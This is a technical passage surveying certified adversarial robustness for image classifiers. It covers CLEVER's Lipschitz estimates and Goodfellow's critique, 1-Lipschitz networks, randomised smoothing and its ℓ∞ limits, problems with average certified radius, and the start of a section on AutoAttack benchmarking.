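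$$d_p(x)\ \ge\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\qquad L_j=\max_{x'}\|\nabla g_j(x')\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

Suppose c's score is 3 higher than one label's and 4 higher than another's, and these leads can change by at most 10 and 20 per unit of change in the input. Dividing each lead by its maximum rate gives 0.3 and 0.2, so no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance. In other networks, the steepest slope may lie far from the image, which makes the bound needlessly small. CLEVER therefore uses only slopes within a radius R of the image and caps the result at R, since the slope could be steeper just outside that radius.

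The one-pixel network from the previous section shows both effects. At x = 0.5, its lead is 0.3 and the nearest error is 0.2 away. The slope has size 1 above x = 0.4 and size 4 below it. Using the steepest slope anywhere gives a bound of 0.3/4 = 0.075. Within R = 0.1 of x, the steepest slope is 1, so the ratio is 0.3 and the cap reduces it to 0.1. Without the cap, the estimated lower bound would be 0.3, which is larger than the true distance of 0.2.

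Finding the steepest slope exactly is as impractical as finding the distance itself. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that even a rough approximation is hard for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, assuming a standard conjecture about 3-SAT. The paper's exact method uses mixed-integer programming and can take exponential time. Stopping it early still gives an upper bound on the slope, and so a valid lower bound on the distance.

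### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

For one image and one wrong label j, CLEVER works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points uniformly from the ball of radius R around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of g_j at each point, and keep only the largest gradient norm.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of L_j.
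5. Divide the lead at the original image by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The untargeted score is the smallest result over all wrong labels.

The fourth step rests on a theorem about the maximum of many independent draws. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, as the gradient norm does:

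$$G(y)=\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\}\ \text{ for } y<a,\qquad G(y)=1\ \text{ for } y\ge a$$

G(y) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y. The parameters b and c set the spread and shape, and a is the end point that CLEVER uses. The value of a can be higher than any gradient norm in the sample.

The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Their gradients take only finitely many values, so with enough draws the maximum equals the largest value and the limiting distribution is a single point. In practice the number of values is very large, and the curve fitted well. On every network, a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject it for at least 93% of the images. But the test checks the fit only where there are samples, and the end point depends on where the gradient in the ball is largest, which the samples may have missed.

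CLEVER samples points uniformly from a ball around the image, and in high dimensions almost all of them fall near the ball's surface. Weng and colleagues used an ℓ2 ball of radius R = 5. For MNIST images, which have 784 dimensions, about 79% of points sampled this way are more than 4.99 from the image. Attacks on the same MNIST networks found errors at average distances of 1.1 to 1.6, where the samples practically never fall.

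### Scores compared with attack distances

Weng and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for eleven networks and compared them with the distances found by the Carlini and Wagner attack and an iterated fast gradient sign attack. The table gives average untargeted results for six of the networks, using whichever attack found the smaller average distance. Bounded ReLU is a defence that caps each unit's output.

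| Network | Attack, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ2 | Attack, ℓ∞ | CLEVER, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

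On average, the scores are below the attack distances, as lower bounds should be. Weng and colleagues conclude from the higher scores that distillation makes networks more resilient. The attack results support this for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the ℓ2 attack distance rose by only 3% while the score rose by 20%. For bounded ReLU on MNIST, the ℓ2 score rose by 16% but the attack distance fell by 11%.

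The results for individual images are a stricter test, because a true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ scores never exceeded it. In ℓ2, the score exceeded the Carlini and Wagner distance for up to 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target label. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but every score that exceeds an attack's distance is wrong as a lower bound. A stronger attack could reveal more of these errors.

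In some targeted tests, even the average score was larger than the average perturbation found by the attack, which a true lower bound could not be. With the least likely label as target, the bounded-ReLU network for MNIST had an average ℓ2 score of 3.31, while the attack's perturbations on the same images averaged only 2.35.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's slope estimates with those of a method that guarantees its results. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average, which makes the score slightly too high. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER's estimate was about 127, while its estimates at every other point were below 4. Only the guaranteed method could show that this was an error and not a real change in the network.

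### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds the input to a fixed set of values before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is almost always zero at randomly sampled points.

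Suppose a one-pixel model has lead g(x) = 10(0.55 − x) and the original pixel is x = 0.5. The lead there is 0.5 and the slope has size 10 everywhere, so CLEVER gives 0.5/10 = 0.05, which is exactly the distance to the error at 0.55.

If we round the pixel up to the next hundredth before it enters the model, any x just above 0.54 becomes 0.55, so the distance shrinks to about 0.04. Rounding also turns the lead into a staircase with vertical jumps. Such a function has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is not meant for it, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. If each ramp is 0.00001 wide, the ramps cover 0.1% of the line. The slope of the lead has magnitude 10,000 on the ramps and is zero elsewhere.

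The chance that 500 random samples all miss the ramps is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If they all miss, the estimated slope is zero and the score goes to its cap, R = 0.5, which is more than twelve times the true distance. If a sample lands on a ramp and CLEVER uses its slope, the score drops to 0.00005, which is a valid lower bound but is 800 times smaller than the true distance, too small to be useful.

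With CLEVER's usual 512,000 samples, at least one would almost certainly land on a ramp this wide. But if the ramps covered only a millionth of the line, all the samples would miss them about 60% of the time, and a designer can make the ramps as narrow as they like. Goodfellow's illustration has 255 steps between black and full brightness, which matches the precision of ordinary image files, so the staircase need not reduce accuracy.

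He adds that rounding in computer arithmetic unintentionally creates similar steps. The gradient of a saturated unit can round to zero, as the softmax gradient did after defensive distillation. CLEVER does not detect this, so a high score can mean either that the model is robust or that the estimate failed.

### The reply

CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the method takes its gradients from the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. They added that its samples cover a wide region, which should help when the gradient is masked only near the image. For layers without a usable gradient, they adopted a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used in attacks, which computes the gradient as if the layer returned its input unchanged. They considered this fair because CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their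 network contains.

They tested the substitute on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing, JPEG compression and reducing each colour channel to 3 bits. Against a random target label, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.278 with JPEG and 0.262 with 3-bit colour, so the masking layers did not inflate the score.

This deals with Goodfellow's staircase when the designer knows it is there. Even then, the result is not a lower bound. In the one-pixel example, the substitute restores the slope of 10 and the score of 0.05, but this score is greater than the true distance, which the rounding has reduced to 0.04.

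The reply also does not help with steep, narrow regions that arise inside a trained network, where there is no separate layer to replace. Weng and colleagues say CLEVER gives reasonable scores "unless backpropagation fails", but they offer no test for this. Their second extension, for networks with smooth activation functions, adds the largest curvature near the image to the calculation. It also estimates that maximum by random sampling, so the same objection applies.

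### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The formula behind CLEVER gives a proven lower bound if the maximum rate of change is known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe networks whose design fixes this rate in advance. The usual choice is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose logit vector never changes by more than the input does in ℓ2 norm.

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector, and a ReLU layer is always 1-Lipschitz. If a network uses only such layers, the product of their Lipschitz constants is at most 1 at any depth. The product was about 790,000 for the network that Szegedy and colleagues examined.

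Deriving the certificate takes three steps. F(x) is the list of logits, and v is the list with 1 in the position of the chosen label c, −1 in the position of a rival label j, and 0 elsewhere.

1. The lead of c over j is v·F(x), and v has length √2.
2. A change δ to the input therefore alters the lead by at most √2·‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖₂.
3. Since the network is 1-Lipschitz, this is at most √2·‖δ‖₂.

The answer cannot change while √2·‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the lead over the second-highest logit, so the certified radius is:

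$$r(x)=\frac{F_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2}$$

Computing it takes one run of the network. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a lead of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have leads close to zero, which make its certified radii too small to be useful. Multiplying the logits would enlarge the leads but also raise the Lipschitz constant. Training therefore has to push the decision boundary away from the images, usually with a loss that penalises leads below √2·ε for the chosen budget ε. *LiST* (2026) notes that the strict limit on the constant often keeps networks from producing the large leads that certification requires.

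### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A network's certified accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget, is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks in nearly all their comparisons. Their network uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and the training updates keep them orthogonal. The network replaces convolutions with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions, which also preserve length.

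The table compares LipNeXt's largest models with BRONet, a leading network of 2025. Budgets are in ℓ2, and 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Images | Budget | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% |
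| ImageNet | 1 | – | 22.4% |

Part of LipNeXt's gain comes from its larger size. On CIFAR-10, it has 512 million parameters and BRONet has 68 million. When the two models were similar in size and trained without computer-generated images, LipNeXt led by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, only BRONet was trained with generated images.

The guarantees reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for the smaller ImageNet budget classified 57.0% of them correctly, and the one trained for a budget of 1 classified 41.0%. The much smaller MobileNet in the CLEVER experiments, which has no guarantee, reached 70.6%. Transformers are also harder to certify, because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

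### Errors in the certifying program

A certificate also depends on the program that computes the Lipschitz constant. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in the code of GloRo, an earlier method that trains networks to have large certified radii. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next. This barely changed the network's real Lipschitz constants, but GloRo's code computed very small ones.

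It then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, all of which the program had certified. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

Correct code can also overestimate the certified radius. Many programs compute a layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. CLEVER makes the same kind of error when its samples miss a steep region. Other methods approach the constant from above, so stopping them early is safe. Tobler and colleagues built their certifier on one of these, used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and proved the code correct with a program verifier, though they acknowledge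 some remaining floating-point problems.

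## Random noise and the certified radius of smoothed classifiers

A classifier can correctly label 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph and still mislabel an image more than a hundred times closer to the photograph than those copies are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with a simple geometric relation. The same relation underlies randomised smoothing, the first method to give certified radii for full-size ImageNet photographs.

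### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise changes each entry of an image by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the decision boundary near the image is flat and everything beyond it is an error, so that the errors fill a half-space. Let D be the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary, and let u be the unit vector pointing from the image straight to the boundary. A noisy copy is misclassified if the noise η moves it further than D in the direction u, that is, if u·η > D.

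The quantity u·η also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many entries the image has. This gives the error rate μ, and from it the distance:

$$\mu=P(u\cdot\eta>D)=\Phi(-D/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

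The number of entries affects only the length of the noise, which is almost always close to σ√d:

| Input | Entries | Typical length of noise | Nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

A random noise vector is long, but it spreads over all directions and typically moves the image only about σ towards the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the boundary. Making errors rarer helps little. If only one noisy copy in a million were wrong instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would still be only 0.48 away.

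### How well real networks fit

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to get an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

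One ImageNet photograph shows both the fit and its limits. At σ = 0.08, the network called 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. On a CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of copies became "frog" at σ = 0.04, for which the formula gives 0.11, and the attack found a frog at 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would match an error rate of 2.1%.)

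The formula failed on the MNIST network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial training had made that network more resistant to small changes but no more accurate on noisy inputs.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, makes no assumption about the boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound is tight when the errors fill a half-space. The distance is measured from the noisy copies, not from the original image. The theorem implies that a network can be robust around noisy images only if it makes almost no errors on them, which is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy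 test images.

Measuring an error rate under noise requires no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort it. Ford and colleagues measured several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had discredited, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have given researchers reason to doubt them before anyone built an adaptive attack.

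### Equal distances, different numbers of errors

The formula runs from an error rate to a distance only because it assumes a shape for the boundary. Without that assumption, the minimum adversarial distance of an image gives no information about how common errors are around it. Here are three invented classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, all with the nearest error 0.23 away:

| Where the errors are | Error rate at σ = 0.1 |
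|---|---|
| In one tiny ball | practically 0% |
| Beyond a flat boundary | 1% |
| Everywhere further away than 0.23 | practically 100% |

An attacker who can search freely can fool all three classifiers equally easily, but with a noisy camera sensor, the first is safe and the third is useless.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for boundary points beyond the nearest one. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per label, that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that caused an error, then repeatedly for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found, for up to 50 directions.

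Without limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten labels would run out of directions that lead to errors after nine steps, because only nine flat boundaries separate the true label from the others. The networks still had nearby errors in further directions. The distance to an error grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. The changes became visible only at about the 20th direction for an adversarially trained network and beyond the 50th for an ordinary one.

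Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each of these subspaces and located the boundary along each by bisection. The boundary usually stayed close between the directions already found, though in a few cases it was much farther away. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions rather than isolated pockets. The sampling makes the boundary look somewhat closer than it is, because they left out directions in which pixel values reached their limits before the boundary. They kept at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

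Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary further from the image and made it flatter. This seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues, who found that an adversarially trained network fits the flat-boundary formula worst. But Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points close to the image, while Gaussian noise reaches many times further out, where the boundary may bend.

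### A vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn the link between noise and distance into a guarantee. They start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new one from it. The smoothed classifier g labels an image with whichever label f gives most often to noisy copies of it:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

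Suppose f gives label c to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker then shifts the image by δ, which has ℓ2 length s. The guarantee comes from working out how many votes c can lose:

1. Among all classifiers that give c the share p at x, find the one whose votes for c fall furthest after the shift. Its errors must lie where the shift raises the density of the noise most.
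2. Those points lie beyond a plane perpendicular to δ. So the worst case is a half-space, and by the earlier formula the plane is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
3. After the shift, the plane is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − s away, and c's share has fallen to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).
4. This share stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius of the smoothed classifier is therefore

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

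With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is 0.58. The formula for r is the formula of Ford and colleagues with μ = 1 − p. It approximates the distance to a real network's own boundary, and is accurate only if that boundary is nearly flat. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a true lower bound for any f, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same construction. Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer shift there is a base classifier with the same p whose smoothed version changes its answer.

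A second version of the certificate also uses the runner-up's share p₂, and gives a radius of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an image even when the leading label has less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 45% and 20%, the radius is 0.18, whereas the simpler formula gives no certificate.

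### Sampling, confidence and the cap on the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
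4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck. If it gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes at σ = 0.25, the lower bound on p is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57, compared with 0.58 if p were set to the observed share of 0.99.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a test set of 10,000 images could have about ten false certificates on average. Verifiers' proofs and Lipschitz certificates don't have this risk because they involve no sampling. The CLEVER score does use sampling, but without a bound on the chance of error.

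Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If all n copies get the same label, the best available lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 that is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.81σ. A classifier that gives one fixed answer to every possible input has an infinite minimum distance, yet this procedure would still certify only 3.81σ. More samples raise the cap very slowly:

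| Samples, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Plots of certified accuracy therefore drop suddenly to zero at the cap, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. The number of samples and the noise level cause this drop, so it is not evidence that the model is weak just beyond that radius.

The other way to raise the cap is to use more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained a base network on noisy ImageNet photographs for each σ, since an ordinary network has never seen such images. These were the best certified accuracies at four radii:

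| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(For radius 2.0 the paper prints σ = 0.50 and 57%, which cannot be right, because the certified radius cannot exceed 1.9 at that noise level.) Eventually, adding more noise lowers the radii. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes this to shrinking decision regions. When the noise reaches far beyond the region where f returns c, other labels win the vote. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.

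### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f, so someone who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee. Suppose f makes an error 0.01 away from an image, in a region so small that noise practically never lands there. All 100,000 votes may then be correct, and g receives the largest possible radius, even though a change of 0.01 can still make f wrong.

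The smoothed classifier g takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. At σ = 0.25, g abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 copies, because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius cannot make another label win but can bring the vote so close to a tie that g usually declines to answer.

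### Why ℓ∞ certificates are small

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. An ℓ∞ change of size ε in d dimensions has an ℓ2 size of at most ε√d, so dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. On an ImageNet photograph, the same radius becomes 0.33/255, which is less than one pixel intensity level. Certifying the common CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

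Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, and for ℓ1 they were right. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 70% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 61% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 2, it certified 43%, compared with 16%. For ℓ∞, three groups proved in early 2020 that better noise cannot help much.

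Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider noise of any distribution that guarantees an ℓp radius ε, with p above 2, for every possible base classifier. They prove that for at least 99% of the pixels, the noise must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\eta_i^2\ \ge\ C\,\varepsilon^2\,d^{\,1-2/p}\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}$$

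where C is a constant and Δ is the lead in vote share that an image needs to earn the guarantee. For ℓ∞ the exponent of d is 1, so the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of pixels. At p = 2 the exponent is 0, and the noise per pixel can stay the same. The reason is that noise can hide a shift only if it is wide in the direction of the shift. Changing every pixel by ε is a shift of ℓ2 length ε√d, and at least d/2 such shifts are perpendicular to one another, so the noise has to be wide almost everywhere. Since pixel values have a fixed range, it eventually swamps the picture.

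In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) bound the largest ℓ∞ radius that noise can certify when it is independent and identically distributed across pixels. The bound shrinks as 1/√d, as the converted Gaussian radius does. With two labels and p = 0.99, no such noise can certify a radius more than about three times the Gaussian radius at the same σ.

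A broader result by Yang and colleagues covers every smoothing method that relies only on the vote shares, even if the noise differs from image to image. In high dimensions, no such method can certify useful accuracy at ℓp radii much larger than order d^(1/p − 1/2), which for ℓ∞ is again 1/√d. A better certificate would need more information about the base classifier.

All three results limit what can be proved from the votes, but a particular smoothed classifier may withstand larger ℓ∞ changes. The barrier also matters less if the extra pixels in a larger image add no detail. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of a picture tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. So σ can be four times as large for the 224 × 224 image, and the larger ℓ2 radius makes up for the larger √d.

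### Why average certified radius is a poor summary

Many papers on smoothing summarise a model by its average certified radius, which is the mean of the radii over the test set, counting zero for every image the model gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found ten papers at major conferences since 2020 that claimed the best results with their own customised models. Seven based the claim on this average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

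Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. If a classifier always gives the same label, every vote is unanimous on images with that label, so their radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which grows without limit as the number of samples n increases. Images it misclassifies contribute zero. The growth is so slow that the theorem alone matters little in practice. With two equally common labels and σ = 1, an average of 3 would take about seven billion samples per image.

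Their worked example, which is more damaging, compares the constant classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image and therefore classifies every image correctly. There are again two equally common labels, and σ = 1.

| Samples per image | Constant classifier | 90% of votes right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
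| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.27 |

The last row follows from the same formulas. The classifiers' ranking changes twice as the number of samples grows, and at the usual 100,000 samples the constant classifier ranks far above the others even though it is wrong on half the images.

A training method that aims for a high average radius does best by perfecting results on easy images and neglecting hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p below one half contributes nothing, so small improvements that leave p below that level don't raise the average.

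To test whether this explains the progress in the field, Sun and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training on noisy images. They discarded images with a low p partway through training, drew the remaining ones more often the larger their approximate radius was, and replaced random noise with noise of the same length chosen to cause errors. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, beside those of CAT-RS, the best earlier method by average radius:

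| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Their method had the highest average of the methods they compared at each of three noise levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it recovered 85% to 97% of the gain over plain noise training. However, it classifies fewer images correctly than plain noise training.

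The experiment shows that a method can raise the average by favouring easy images, but the changes had different effects when tested separately. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images lowered accuracy at radius 0 only from 81.3% to 81.2% and raised it at every larger radius listed. Using the specially chosen noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. Much of the damage to hard images therefore came from the altered noise rather than from discarding images. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, as the table shows. The average does not show the radii at which the accuracy curves cross.

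They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. They also suggest publishing the whole distribution of p, so that comparisons hold at any number of samples. One model is better than another at every sample size if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its images have a p above that threshold.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Recent work reaches much higher certified accuracy than the 2019 networks, largely through better base classifiers. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a generative model first removes the noise and a strong image classifier then labels the cleaned picture. The guarantee still holds because the two together count as the base classifier f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adapts this approach to the mismatch between denoised and ordinary images, and reports some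 of the highest figures for ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Robustified denoising, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% |

The 2019 column shows results at the best noise level for each radius (the figure for 1.5 is from Sun and colleagues' retest), while the 2025 column shows a single model. That model's zero at 2.0 is probably due to the cap, not a sudden loss of robustness. At a radius of 1, the 64% is almost three times LipNeXt's certified accuracy, but each certificate has a small risk of error and takes thousands of runs instead of one. The 2025 paper still reports the average certified radius.

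*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a second network to choose the noise level, σ, for each image. The paper reports strong results at both small and large radii, which a single noise level cannot deliver. Choosing σ for each image without further safeguards would break the proof, because an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. According to Sun and colleagues, early methods that chose σ this way usually had that flaw, though later ones avoid it.

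Plain Gaussian smoothing remains much weaker. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newer images in the style of CIFAR-10. The method certified 39.1% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, 24.0% at 0.5 and 11.9% at 0.7, and the median certified radius was 0.25.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% at the same radii for the uniform-noise method of Yang and colleagues. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. The resulting radius is guaranteed only if the calculation also bounds the error of that approximation. Otherwise it is an estimate of a lower bound, and Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER applies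 to it too.

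## Thirty robust image classifiers ranked across norms and budgets

Robust models are usually ranked by their robust accuracy at a single budget. Like the average certified radius, this measure has the weakness of reducing a whole robustness curve to one number. Scionis and colleagues estimated full curves for 30 image classifiers in four norms and found that a model's rank can change a great deal with the budget and with the norm.

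### RobustBench and AutoAttack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy at fixed budgets. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

The figures come from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled from four attacks. They run in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into errors:

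1. APGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
2. APGD runs again with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits.
3. FAB aims at the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients.

The loss in the second step is a variant of this one, where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits:

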